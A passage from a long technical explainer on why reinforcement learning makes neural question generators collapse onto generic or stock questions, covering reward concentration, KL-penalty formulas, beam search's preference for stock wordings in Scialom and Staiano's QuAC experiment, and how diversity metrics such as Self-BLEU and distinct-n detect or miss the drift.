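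*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) disputes part of this. It confirms that reinforcement learning generally makes the distribution more concentrated, though less so when the model explores more by sampling at a higher temperature. But the gains in BLEU did not follow the increases in concentration. Scaling the rewards improved BLEU without concentrating the distribution any more than ordinary training did, so a translation model can clearly learn something from the reward. Both studies still agree that the distribution narrows during training, which is the more relevant result for question generators.

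### Updates from the top of the beam

The REINFORCE formula requires questions drawn at random from the policy, but Yuan and colleagues took theirs from beam search. Random samples had failed, and they suggest this was because the samples represented the policy's most probable questions less well and made the updates noisier. They also tried picking k words at random from the 2k best at each step of the beam search, but saw no improvement.

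Using beam search instead of random sampling made training stable, but it also restricted what the generator could learn. Suppose the policy gives an excellent question a probability of 0.5% and ranks it below a dozen weaker ones. Random sampling would find it about once in 200 attempts and reinforce it. Beam search returns the same top questions until the policy changes, so the excellent question never receives a reward. Its probability can rise only indirectly, if the updates make competing questions less likely or if it shares wording with a question that scored well.

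Choshen and colleagues argue that beam search explores less than sampling and should worsen the peakiness effect. They also point out that using beam search makes the update an incorrect estimate, because its formula assumes random draws from the policy.

Random sampling isn't a complete solution either. In another simulation, Choshen and colleagues gave one target word a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable words a reward of 1, and every other word 0. REINFORCE made the target the most probable word within 100,000 steps only when it had started as the second most probable. When the target started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. The simulation involved choosing a single word, but a whole question requires a dozen or so such choices, so a good question with several unusual words would presumably be even harder to make probable.

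The same obstacle applies to a generic question that starts out rare. A generic question usually comes to dominate only if it is already fairly common in the supervised model's outputs or gains probability from training on other passages.

### Why the surviving question tends to be generic

The analysis so far treats each passage separately, so it implies only that training would concentrate probability on one question per passage. This would be candidate narrowing, and each of those questions could still be specific to its passage. Explaining generic collapse also requires considering that the same parameters generate the questions for every passage.

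Suppose an update rewards question y on one passage. To a first approximation, its effect on question y′ for another passage is

> change in log π(y′ | passage 2) ≈ step size × (r − b) × [∇log π(y | passage 1) · ∇log π(y′ | passage 2)]

The product in square brackets is large when the two questions depend on the same parameters in the same way, and it should be especially large when they consist of the same words. An update that rewards "what year did this happen?" on the Hastings passage therefore tends to make that question more probable on a passage about a bridge. An update that rewards "who conquered king harold ii?" has much less effect on the bridge passage, because the name doesn't occur there.

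Reinforcement adds up across passages, so a generic question can collect more of it than a specific question that scores higher on its own passage. For example, across 100 passages, a generic question might score 0.1 above the baseline on 80 and 0.2 below it on the other 20, for a total advantage of 8 − 4 = 4. A specific question might score 0.3 above the baseline on the one passage it fits. If the policy samples both questions equally often wherever they apply, the generic question collects about 13 times as much reinforcement.

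Sharing parameters across passages may cause the drift toward common wording, but none of the experiments described here tests this in isolation. A direct test could compare one generator trained on many passages with separate copies each trained on a single passage. If sharing parameters is the cause, the shared generator should drift more than the separate copies.

The argument from shared parameters supports a drift toward common templates more strongly than a drift toward questions with no specific content, because a template such as "when did [event] take place?" can use most of the same parameters across passages and still name the right event. Yuan and colleagues' generator could copy words from the passage, which makes such templates easy to learn. Consistent with this, most of the "what year" questions in Xie and colleagues' experiment still named something from the passage. The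 reward also affects how specific the questions are. Rao and Daumé III's generators produced more specific questions when the reward favored questions that suited a particular product.

Choshen and colleagues' full translation experiment provides good indirect evidence that concentration spreads between inputs. The model rarely saw the same combination of source sentence and preceding words more than a few times, yet average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82 across a sample of 1,000 such contexts. If each context had had its own parameters, so few updates per context could hardly have lowered entropy this much.

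The closest example of this outcome comes from image captioning, where models trained with reinforcement learning scored well but described images vaguely. Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto (2022), in *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning*, explain this by combining two earlier findings. Supervised text generators already put too much probability on words that are frequent in their training data, and reinforcement learning then samples and rewards mostly those words. Rare words lose probability because they are seldom sampled and so seldom rewarded.

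To check this, they sampled five captions per training image from a supervised model and from one trained with reinforcement learning. They sorted the vocabulary of roughly 9,500 words by frequency in the human captions, divided it into 200 groups, and counted how often each model used words from each group. The reinforcement learning model was clearly confined to the most frequent words, compared with the human captions and the supervised model. Its five most probable words typically held 99% of the probability at each step.

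Honda and colleagues generated the test captions with beam search, and the model used 753 different words in them. It gave four different images the same caption, leaving out details such as "tied" and "docked", two words it never produced during the evaluation. Beam search probably contributed to these results, but it can't explain the frequency analysis, which used random samples. Later fine-tuning on human captions brought back many of the missing words.

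The captioning experiment shows that a model can lose the words it needs to be specific while its reward goes up. For a question generator, those words would be the names and unusual verbs that tie a question to its passage. The experiment doesn't show whether an answerability reward would have the same effect, because the captioning reward measured overlap with human captions.

### What a KL penalty changes

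Instead of mixing in supervised training, as Yuan and colleagues did, developers of large language models more often use a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With a(y) as the probability under the starting model, the objective becomes

> J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β × Σ π(y) log( π(y) / a(y) )

The number β sets the price of moving away from the starting model. For any β above zero there is exactly one best policy:

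> p(y) = a(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof takes one step. Substituting a(y) = Z p(y) exp(−r(y)/β) turns the objective into β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and p. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals p.

The four questions from the earlier example show how much depends on β.

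| Question | Reward | Starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.9 | 5% | 7% | 47% | 90% |
| Specific A | 0.6 | 30% | 30% | 14% | 1% |
| Specific B | 0.7 | 25% | 27% | 32% | 8% |
| Specific C | 0.5 | 40% | 36% | 7% | 0.2% |
| Average reward | | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

At β = 1 the policy barely changes, while at β = 0.05 the generic question gets nearly all the probability. The average reward rises steadily as β decreases, so tracking it alone would not reveal this concentration.

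The effect is even stronger across passages. Suppose a second passage has the same numbers, with three specific questions of its own and the same generic one. The chance of generating the same question for both passages is 0.25% under the starting model, 22% after training with β = 0.1, and 81% with β = 0.05.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used the same formula to compare any two outputs. Z cancels, which leaves

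> log( p(y₁) / p(y₂) ) = log( a(y₁) / a(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

A fixed difference in reward therefore multiplies the ratio of probabilities, and a small β makes that multiplier very large. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one output more than 10⁴³ times as probable as another that started out equally probable. A perfectly trained policy then gives a single output, and better optimization would only bring a policy closer to that result.

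The formula also gives the β at which two questions are equally probable. For the generic question and specific B in the example, this value is 0.2 / log 5, or about 0.12. At any lower β, the generic question is the most probable of the four.

The scale of the reward matters as much as β, so a value of β that is safe for one answerability reward can be far too small for another. Xie and colleagues' logarithmic reward is about 2.3 higher for a question with a confidence of 0.99 than for one with 0.90. With that reward and β = 1, training would multiply the probability of the more confident question relative to the other by 10. If the reward were the confidence itself, that ratio would rise by only 9%.

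When two questions earn the same reward, the last term disappears and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the starting model, whatever the value of β. If "what year did this happen?" earns the same reward as the specific questions, the best policy doesn't make it more likely relative to them. A rare specific question also stays less likely than a common generic one with the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues count this among the causes of collapse, because correct answers that start out rare stay rare.

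*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that the policy cannot collapse. Its reason is that the best policy gives every output some probability if the starting model does. The mathematics is correct, but the guarantee is weak because that probability can be very small. At β = 0.05, Specific C has a probability of 0.2%, so a user who asked for ten questions would almost certainly not see it.

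### Why trained models can collapse further than the formula predicts

The formula describes the best of all possible policies. The model will learn that policy only if it can represent it and training finds it.

GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, to produce either 1 or 2 at random, and gave both answers a reward of 1. The two answers should have kept their original ratio, according to the formula for ties. Instead, the model ended up giving only one answer in all but one of the ordinary runs, across several values of β. That answer was usually 1, which had been more likely from the start.

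GX-Chen and colleagues present this result as support for their theory, but it is more extreme than the theory predicts. The best policy would still have given both answers unless the original model almost never answered 2. Two effects during training, the early advantage of common outputs and chance in sampling, more likely explain why the model lost one answer completely.

Dymetman gives a different reason, based on the limits of what the model can represent. As β shrinks, the best policy for a 0-or-1 reward approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the starting model with every failing output removed and the rest in their original proportions. For questions, this would remove only the unanswerable ones. But a real model builds its output one word at a time and may be unable to match those proportions. It can always memorize one passing output. When β is small, a slight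 increase in the share of passing outputs outweighs any loss of variety, so training favors memorizing that output over keeping a varied policy that occasionally fails.

Dymetman illustrated this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, which pass if the first symbol equals the last. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass. The model generated each symbol based only on the previous one, so it had no access to the first symbol when generating the last. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it could produce by repeating the previous symbol. At β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. The same limited model could have come much closer to the filtered model, but its sequences would have failed more often.

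Another experiment removed the limitation, so that the policy could represent the filtered model exactly, but the policy still collapsed when β was very small. The early updates raised the share of passing outputs so steeply that the policy became stuck near a single output. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate β reduced the problem considerably.

Dymetman calls the general argument a qualitative prediction and doesn't claim a formal guarantee. Applying it to question generators is even less rigorous, but the parallel is plausible. A question that makes sense for almost any passage is easy to produce reliably, much as repeating a symbol is. To ask a specific question, the generator must pick out the right names and connect them correctly, and it can fail at either step.

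Wang and colleagues report a more favorable result for the KL penalty. In their route-finding experiment, models trained with the penalty kept producing many different routes, while models trained without it ended with a single route for each pair of endpoints. A stronger penalty preserved more routes but lowered accuracy on the training data. The researchers conclude that the penalty preserves variety and helps on new problems when the starting model is already capable, but can limit a weak model's improvement by keeping it close to its initial mistakes.

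These findings are compatible, because a capable starting model can reach a high pass rate without such a small β. For 0-or-1 rewards, Dymetman's formula gives the β at which the best policy reaches a chosen pass rate. To reach 90%, β has to be 0.23 if the starting model passes 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it passes half the time. Human raters judged about 67% of questions answerable for both Xie and colleagues' supervised model and Zhu and Hauff's. If a 0-or-1 reward matched those judgments, a β of about 0.67 would be enough to reach 90%. That is hundreds of times larger than the 0.001 that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common.

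Collapse is also milder in some realistic tasks. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on open-ended chat requests and counted how many meaningfully distinct answers it gave. The average went from 4.01 to 3.96, well within the margin of error. Another meaning-based measure fell from 0.220 to 0.193, while variety in word sequences rose. A reward model that scores chat responses probably produces fewer exact ties than a check for the digits 1 and 2, and a chat request usually allows many more good answers.

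Researchers also disagree about whether the form of the penalty causes the loss of variety. The usual version is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the new policy's outputs. The forward version averages over the starting model's outputs and heavily penalizes the new policy for dropping outputs the starting model produced. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the loss of variety to the field's reliance on the reverse version. GX-Chen and colleagues found that both versions can lead to collapse, and that the strength of the penalty and the size of the reward differences matter more than the choice between them. Dymetman favors objectives that match the filtered model directly.

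The favorable result also depends on the starting model, because a KL penalty preserves that model's tendencies, including any tendency to ask generic questions. Rao and Daumé III's supervised generator already asked "What are the dimensions?" before any reinforcement learning. If such a question earned the same reward as more specific ones, even a perfectly trained policy with a KL penalty would ask it as often, relative to them, as the starting model did.

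## How beam search brings the generic question to the top

A generator can ask a generic question about most passages even when its policy gives that question only a few percent of the probability. Beam search looks for the most probable sequence of words. The probability of a specific question is split among its many possible wordings, while a stock question, meaning a generic question with one fixed wording, keeps all its probability in a single sequence. The best-documented example is "Are there any other interesting aspects about this article?", which Scialom and Staiano's generator asked about both the Seekers and Phil Spector.

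### A small probability tree

This example uses the passage about the Seekers, who worked on a cruise ship and then found a booking agency in London. The policy gives the first word these invented probabilities: "what" 0.40, "did" 0.20, "are" 0.12, "who" 0.10, "when" 0.10 and "how" 0.08. To keep the tree small, the next step adds one word and the last step adds the rest of the question.

| First two words | Probability so far | Most probable ending | Whole question |
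|---|---|---|---|
| what was | 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.200 | the name of the band? (0.30) | 0.060 |
| did they | 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.140 | have any other albums? (0.50) | 0.070 |
| are there | 0.12 × 0.95 = 0.114 | any other interesting aspects about this article? (0.98) | 0.112 |
| what did | 0.40 × 0.27 = 0.108 | they do in london? (0.60) | 0.065 |

After "what was", the other endings have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, and after "did they", the other endings have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20. Everywhere else, a single alternative has all the remaining probability.

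Greedy decoding, which is beam search with a width of 1, picks "what", then "was", then "the name of the band?" It drops "are" at the first step, so it never reaches the question that starts with "are", which is almost twice as probable.

With a width of 3, the search keeps "what", "did" and "are". After the second word it keeps "what was", "did they" and "are there", and drops "what did", which is slightly less probable. It then completes all three and returns the stock question, which has the highest probability, 0.112. The stock question's probability fell by 88% at the first word and barely fell after that. The question about the band had a likely first word, but at every later step some of the probability went to alternative wordings.

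Real searches also have to compare questions of different lengths. Many divide the log probability by the number of tokens (here, words and punctuation marks), which helps long questions made of near-certain words. The stock question has ten tokens and the band question has eight, so after this division the two would tie even if the stock question's total probability were only 0.03. Stopping rules can instead hurt long questions. According to *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (2022), widely used software stops once it has k finished candidates and discards the unfinished ones, so a long question can be discarded because it finishes late.

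### When training sharpens the tree

Reinforcement learning tends to make already probable words more probable, as Choshen and colleagues found in machine translation. We can imitate this crudely by raising every probability in the tree to a power greater than 1, then rescaling each set of alternatives to add up to 1.

| | Original tree | Power of 1.2 | Power of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| what was the name of the band? | 0.060 | 0.076 | 0.156 |
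| did they have any other albums? | 0.070 | 0.078 | 0.092 |
| are there any other interesting aspects about this article? | 0.112 | 0.103 | 0.060 |
| Returned at width 1 | band | band | band |
| Returned at width 3 | stock question | albums | band |
| Returned at width 5 | stock question | stock question | band |

With mild sharpening, beam search still finds the stock question, but only with a wider beam. "Are there" falls to fourth place after the second word, so a width of 3 drops it and a width of 5 keeps it. Stronger sharpening removes the stock question at every width. Sharpening puts it at a disadvantage because its first word was an uncommon choice and its later words were already so close to certain that their probabilities could barely rise.

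This imitation leaves out the reward. If training rewarded the stock question, "are" would gain probability, and once it became more likely than "what", even greedy decoding would return the stock question. The change can therefore be visible in greedy output but not with wide beams, where the stock question may have ranked first from the start.

### The same pattern in translation

Researchers have measured this pattern most closely in machine translation. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) found that in 1.1% to 2.0% of the training pairs, the "translation" was largely a copy of the original sentence. The model gave the first word of a copy a very low probability, but after three copied words it was almost certain to continue copying. On English–French, copies made up 2.6% of the output at beam width 1 and 3.5% at width 20. Adding copies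 to clean training data at a rate of just 1% lowered the score at width 20 by 3.3 BLEU points.

Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, saw the same thing in three text generation tasks. Wider beams favored sequences with a very improbable word early and probable words after it, and these sequences tended to get lower evaluation scores. When they barred the search from choosing such improbable early words, wide beams no longer lowered quality.

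A supervised model can also continue a text unrelated to its input. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested a model on subjects it had not trained on. After the first few words, it gave random unrelated sentences about the same probability per word as correct translations. In one version of the model, fluent but unrelated translations rose from 27% of the output at beam width 1 to 39% at beam width 50. Training on whole sentences scored with BLEU lowered these figures to 24% and 32%.

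Beam search is working as intended when it puts a generic question first, because it looks for high-probability outputs. Ott and colleagues note that even a model that matched its training data perfectly could return a copy of the source sentence, if no single good translation was as probable as the copy. *Investigating Label Bias in Beam Search for Open-ended Text Generation* (2020) likewise attributes most bad beam outputs in dialogue to the model's probabilities, and concludes that a better search would probably not help.

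### Where the stock question came from

*QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) contains about 98,000 questions from conversations between pairs of crowdworkers. One worker, the student, saw an article's opening paragraph and the title of a hidden section, and asked questions about that section. The other, the teacher, answered with excerpts from it.

About 20% of the questions had no answer in the section, and a conversation ended after more than two of these. The workers' pay depended on the number of completed turns. Students whose questions went unanswered often asked the teacher for anything interesting, which is sensible for someone who can't see the text. In a conversation about the invasion of Gaelic Ireland, one student asked whether invasions were common, got no answer, and then asked "Are there any other interesting aspects about this article?" The student then learned about a papal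 bull of 1155.

Scialom and Staiano trained their generator on the article text before each answer, without the earlier conversation. Its input therefore didn't show when a student had just failed to get an answer, which is the best clue that the stock question will come next. The generator could only learn that this question was fairly common, whatever the article was about.

The stock question made up 4.18% of the training questions. A policy that reproduced this rate on every passage would give that exact wording a probability of about 4%. A specific question of eight tokens would need an average probability of about 0.67 per token to match that. A policy that spreads probability over many reasonable questions may not give any specific question that much.

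### The *Ask to Learn* experiment

Scialom and Staiano wanted a generator that asks what a curious reader would ask next. The question should be relevant to the text it has read, but that text should not answer it. They used BERT as the QA model and measured its confidence in its preferred answer twice. QA_source is its confidence when it reads the text the generator saw, and QA_context is its confidence when it reads the surrounding paragraph. The reward is

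> r = QA_context − QA_source

As in Xie and colleagues' experiment, the answer doesn't have to be correct.

The generator was a transformer with only two layers, though a six-layer version gave similar results. It trained on a mix of two losses:

> loss = γ × L_RL + (1 − γ) × L_supervised
>
> L_RL = ( r(greedy question) − r(sampled question) ) × log P(sampled question)

For each passage, the generator samples one question and writes another by greedy decoding. The greedy question's reward is the baseline. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues introduced this baseline in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016).

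Training therefore never applied the reward directly to what a wide beam would return. In *GrammarRL* (2026), each update instead uses three random samples plus the best output of a three-wide beam. In Scialom and Staiano's setup, this would have applied the reward to the stock question on many more passages, which could have either discouraged or reinforced it.

After training, they generated questions for the QuAC test passages at beam widths of 1, 3 and 5. BLEU-1 and BLEU-4 measure overlap with the human question in single words and four-word sequences. A higher Self-BLEU-4 means the generated questions resemble each other more. The last column, which is not in their paper, is the average reward, calculated as their average QA_context minus their average QA_source, on the same scale of 0 to 100.

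| Questions from | Width | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | Self-BLEU-4 | QA_source | QA_context | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | – | – | 57.57 | 44.50 | 48.94 | 4.44 |
| Supervised model | 1 | 31.94 | 4.31 | 99.09 | 48.86 | 48.32 | −0.54 |
| Supervised model | 3 | 26.92 | 8.79 | 99.50 | 35.80 | 40.96 | 5.16 |
| Supervised model | 5 | 22.26 | 9.59 | 99.83 | 29.88 | 38.48 | 8.60 |
| After reinforcement learning | 1 | 30.19 | 3.72 | 99.79 | 57.54 | 55.38 | −2.16 |
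| After reinforcement learning | 3 | 32.15 | 6.10 | 99.79 | 41.36 | 42.95 | 1.59 |
| After reinforcement learning | 5 | 26.06 | 9.85 | 99.87 | 35.03 | 41.63 | 6.60 |

As the beam widens, the supervised model's BLEU-1 falls by almost ten points while its BLEU-4 more than doubles. The stock question probably explains both changes, because it shares few words with most human questions but matches every four-word sequence when the human asked the same question.

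Scialom and Staiano report that roughly 80% of the generated test questions began with "are". Their explanation is that greedy decoding discards the stock question as soon as another word is more probable, while a wider beam keeps it until its later words give it the highest score.

They also printed the outputs for two QuAC passages.

| Questions from | Width | The Seekers | Phil Spector |
|---|---|---|---|
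| Supervised model | 1 | what was the name of the band? | what was his first album? |
| Supervised model | 3 | are there any other interesting aspects about this article? | what happened in 1985? |
| Supervised model | 5 | are there any other interesting aspects about this article? | are there any other interesting aspects about this article? |
| After reinforcement learning | 1 | what was the name of the album? | what was the name of the album? |
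| After reinforcement learning | 3 | did they have any other albums? | what was the name of the album? |
| After reinforcement learning | 5 | are there any other interesting aspects about this article? | did he have any other albums? |

The human question about the Seekers was hardly more specific: "what else can you tell me about thier discovery?" For Spector, the human asked whether *Death of a Ladies' Man*, named in the section title, was an album.

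### What reinforcement learning changed

The supervised model already generated the stock question for both passages at width 5, so reinforcement learning did not introduce it. The wording came from the training data, and beam search moved it to the top.

In the printed examples, after reinforcement learning, the generic question first appeared at beam width 5 instead of 3 for the Seekers passage and disappeared for the Spector passage. The mildly sharpened tree also delays the generic question, but its probabilities were invented to fit the Seekers example, and two passages are too few to establish a trend.

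At beam width 1, reinforcement learning seems to have made the output more generic. The supervised model generated a different question for each passage, while the reinforced model generated a question asking for the name of an album for both passages. Self-BLEU-4 rose from 99.09 to 99.79, but the supervised score was already so close to 100 that it could hardly rise further, however much more repetitive the questions became.

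The supervised part of the loss probably also helped preserve the stock question, because about 4% of the human questions used for training throughout the second stage were still "Are there any other interesting aspects about this article?"

In other tasks, reinforcement learning usually makes beam width matter less. Before reinforcement learning, Rennie and colleagues' simplest captioning model scored 90.9 with greedy decoding and 94.0 with beam search on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions. After it, the model scored 106.3 with both methods. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, widening the beam from 5 to 50 lowered the supervised model's score by 0.24 BLEU points and the best reinforced model's by 0.05. When training concentrates probability on fewer outputs, a wider search is less likely to change the result. The output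 of Scialom and Staiano's reinforced model still changed a lot with beam width, so its training probably concentrated probability less, or beam search favored the stock question more strongly.

### The reward preferred the stock output

The supervised model's questions received an average reward of −0.54 at beam width 1 and 8.60 at beam width 5, while human questions averaged 4.44. The width-5 output, which the stock question affected most, therefore scored almost twice as high as the human questions. These figures are calculated from reported averages, and they don't separate the stock question from the other questions the model asked at width 5.

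Between beam widths 1 and 5, QA_context fell by 9.8 points, but QA_source fell by 19.0. The reward is QA_context minus QA_source, so it rose even though BERT became less confident with both texts. A question can therefore be rewarded for being hard to answer from the source, even if the surrounding paragraph doesn't answer it well either. "Are there any other interesting aspects about this article?" has no obvious short answer in either text, so it's a good candidate for producing this pattern.

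Reinforcement learning also lowered the average reward at every width, by 1.6, 3.6 and 2.0 points. At width 1 it raised QA_context by 7.1 points, as intended, but it also raised QA_source by 8.7 points. The generator learned to ask questions that looked more answerable from any text, which is roughly what would have happened with a plain answerability reward.

Scialom and Staiano suggest that the QA_source values were high because BERT had trained only on answerable questions and because QuAC's more open-ended questions are harder for it to evaluate. That may explain why the reward was unreliable, but not why training failed to raise it. The generator may have improved only on its training passages, or the supervised loss and general sharpening may have affected it more than the reward did. Scialom and Staiano don't report the reward during training, so their results can't distinguish between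 these explanations.

Their definition of QA_context adds some doubt. They compute it on the paragraph with the sentence that answers the human question removed, so a human question should often have no answer there. For QuAC, the later version of their paper defines the source text as this same shortened paragraph, which would make the reward zero for every question. The two averages differ, so the actual calculation must have used different texts.

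The reward worked better on SQuAD. Scialom and Staiano trained on about 25,000 pairs of a question and a sentence that did not contain its answer. The same subtraction there gives −5.74 for the supervised model, 0.11 after reinforcement learning and 20.81 for human questions. Training increased the reward, and human questions scored by far the highest. SQuAD's questions ask for facts, with no equivalent stock question, and wider beams improved all the measures. The SQuAD models still wrote loosely related questions. Given a sentence about Super Bowl crowds in San Francisco, three of the four generated "how many people live in san diego?"

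### Did reinforcement learning improve diversity?

Scialom and Staiano conclude that reinforcement learning made the questions more diverse but slightly worse phrased. Their Self-BLEU scores, which rise as diversity falls, suggest that the questions became less diverse in four of five comparisons. On SQuAD, Self-BLEU-4 rose from 72.60 to 76.48, but it fell from 81.63 to 80.52 for models that had first trained on ordinary question generation. On QuAC, it rose at all three beam widths.

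The human ratings can't settle the matter because none of them measured variety across passages. Three people rated questions for 50 SQuAD examples, one question at a time, on qualities such as relevance and soundness. Reinforcement learning raised relevance from 2.54 to 2.65 on a five-point scale and lowered soundness from 3.21 to 3.09, with similar small changes for the pretrained models.

Scialom and Staiano published a revised version at the COLING conference in 2020, with the same results and the same conclusion about diversity. The revision leaves out the printed outputs, which are the clearest evidence of repetition. It adds the hypothesis that balancing QA_context against QA_source might stop the generator from writing meaningless questions that fool the QA model. The experiment doesn't test that directly, but on QuAC, human questions clearly didn't get the higher reward even with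 the balance.

### Why the other candidates look like the first

The five highest-scoring questions from a beam search seldom express five different ideas. *Diverse Beam Search* (2016) shows a typical list from image captioning, for a photo of broccoli. All six captions begin with "A close up of a", and most of the differences are small, such as a plate instead of a bowl.

Beam search favors small edits to the best question. Suppose the best question contains "band", which had probability 0.5, and "group" had probability 0.3 in the same position. If the other words keep their probabilities, the version with "group" is 60% as probable as the best question and probably ranks second. A question about a different fact needs high probabilities across all its words to rank that high. It also diverges from the best question early, so it can be pruned at every later step, while an edit to the last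 few words can be pruned at only one or two.

A wider beam adds little variety. *Massive-scale Decoding for Text Generation using Lattices* (2021) reports that repeatedly doubling the beam size from 16 to 128 added few new word pairs.

A list of near-copies can make a policy look narrower than it is. Suppose a policy gives 30% of its probability to questions about the cruise ship, spread over 30 wordings at 1% each, and 11% to the stock question. Random sampling would produce a ship question almost three times as often as the stock question. Beam search would rank the stock question first, and a few slight variations of it could fill the remaining places. This is why *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, warns that such lists represent the ambiguity of language poorly.

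Ott and colleagues found that the five translations in a beam together accounted for 14.6% of the model's probability on average. In a separate test, they matched each output to the closest of ten human translations of the same sentence. Five beam outputs matched only 1.9 different human translations on average. With 200 outputs each, beam search matched 5.0 and random sampling matched 7.4. Random samples also used words about as often as the training data did, while beam search overused common words and underused rare ones. The 80% figure in Scialom and Staiano's results therefore reflects both the policy and the search. The policy itself may have generated the stock question far less often.

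The same list can also hide how narrow a policy has become. Beam search returns distinct sequences, so a width of 5 gives five different questions even if the policy puts 99% of its probability on one of them. Rennie and colleagues printed the five best captions for a photo of a boat beside a building. Before reinforcement learning, all five were variants of "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it". Afterward, the list included a boat, a street sign and an umbrella. The list looked more varied even though the model had become much more certain, with the average probability per word of the top caption rising from about 0.29 to 0.82.

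These effects matter less for generators that sample their questions, as many language models now do. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes beam search as suitable for tasks with a fairly predictable output length, such as translation, and less suitable for dialogue or stories. Beam search itself still produces near-copies, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as its standard result.

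## How the drift is measured

Beam search can exaggerate or hide a policy's repetition, so a diversity score means little unless researchers state how they generated the questions. They also need to choose whether to compare the candidates for one passage, which reveals candidate narrowing, or questions about different passages, which reveals generic collapse. Researchers can use most of the common measures for either comparison, but the results will be very different.

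### Four generators on four passages

In a hypothetical example, four generators each sample five questions for each of four passages. The questions below are for one of those passages, the two-sentence text about the Battle of Hastings.

| Varied | Near-copies | Stock list | One question |
|---|---|---|---|
| where did harold die? | in what year did william conquer england? | what year did this happen? | what year did this happen? |
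| who conquered england? | in what year did william invade england? | who was involved? | what year did this happen? |
| which king died? | in what year did william take england? | where did it take place? | what year did this happen? |
| when was hastings fought? | in what year did william seize england? | what was the outcome? | what year did this happen? |
| what title did william hold? | in what year did william win england? | which country is mentioned? | what year did this happen? |

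On the other three passages, the stock-list and one-question generators repeat these questions exactly. The varied and near-copy generators produce new questions in the same pattern, and their questions about different passages never share a two-word sequence.

*Texygen* (2018), a platform for comparing text generators, introduced Self-BLEU. It scores each generated text with BLEU, using the other generated texts as references, and averages the results. The version that counts single words and two-word sequences is

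> Self-BLEU-2 = average of √(share of words found in the others × share of two-word sequences found in the others)

BLEU also penalizes short texts, but this makes no difference here. In "in what year did william conquer england?", six of the seven words and four of the six two-word sequences also occur in the near-copies. The score is √(6/7 × 4/6) = 0.76, or 76 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

*ReviewAgents* (2025) defines distinct-n as the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number of n-word sequences. The five near-copies contain 30 two-word sequences, of which 14 are different, so distinct-2 is 0.47.

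Embedding similarity compares meanings. An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, and questions with similar meanings should get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of lists a and b is a·b / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when the directions match. The similarities in this example are assumed to be 1 for identical questions, 0.9 for questions that ask for the same fact in other words, and 0.2 for all other pairs.

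| Measure | Varied | Near-copies | Stock list | One question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU-2 within a passage | 0 | 76 | 0 | 100 |
| Self-BLEU-2 against the other passages | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Distinct-2 within a passage | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Distinct-2 over all 20 questions | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Unique questions out of 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| Share with the most common two-word opening | 5% | 25% | 20% | 100% |
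| Embedding similarity within a passage | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Embedding similarity against the other passages | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The stock list and the varied questions get the same scores on every measure computed within a passage, even though none of the stock questions depends on the passage. Counting unique questions detects the stock list but not the near-copies.

Average embedding similarity across passages is also a poor way to detect a stock list of questions. Each stock question has three identical copies among the 15 questions about other passages, but the other 12 comparisons lower the average to 0.36. Using only each question's similarity to its closest match would give 1.00.

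The near-copies' most common opening makes up a larger share of questions than the stock list's only because there are so few passages. With 1,000 passages and a different opening for each, that share would fall to 0.1% for the near-copies and stay at 20% for the stock list.

### One question per passage, or several

If researchers put all 20 questions into a single Self-BLEU calculation, the near-copies score 76 even though they are specific to their passages. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, avoided this by calculating two separate numbers. Where D is any diversity measure, they are

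> diversity within inputs = average over inputs of D(all outputs for that input)
>
> diversity across inputs = D(one output from each input)

The measurement used 500 inputs with 16 random samples each. With only a few inputs, random sampling can hide a stock list. Suppose a generator picks at random from five stock questions and writes one for each passage. Across four passages it will produce about three different questions on average, which looks fairly varied, but across 500 it will still produce only five.

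### Faults in the measures

Self-BLEU scores from different papers are rarely comparable, and the gap between two models can depend on the maximum length of the word sequences used in the calculation. In *Texygen*'s results, a supervised model scored 0.916 and the adversarially trained LeakGAN scored 0.966 with sequences of up to two words. With sequences of up to five words, they scored 0.408 and 0.780.

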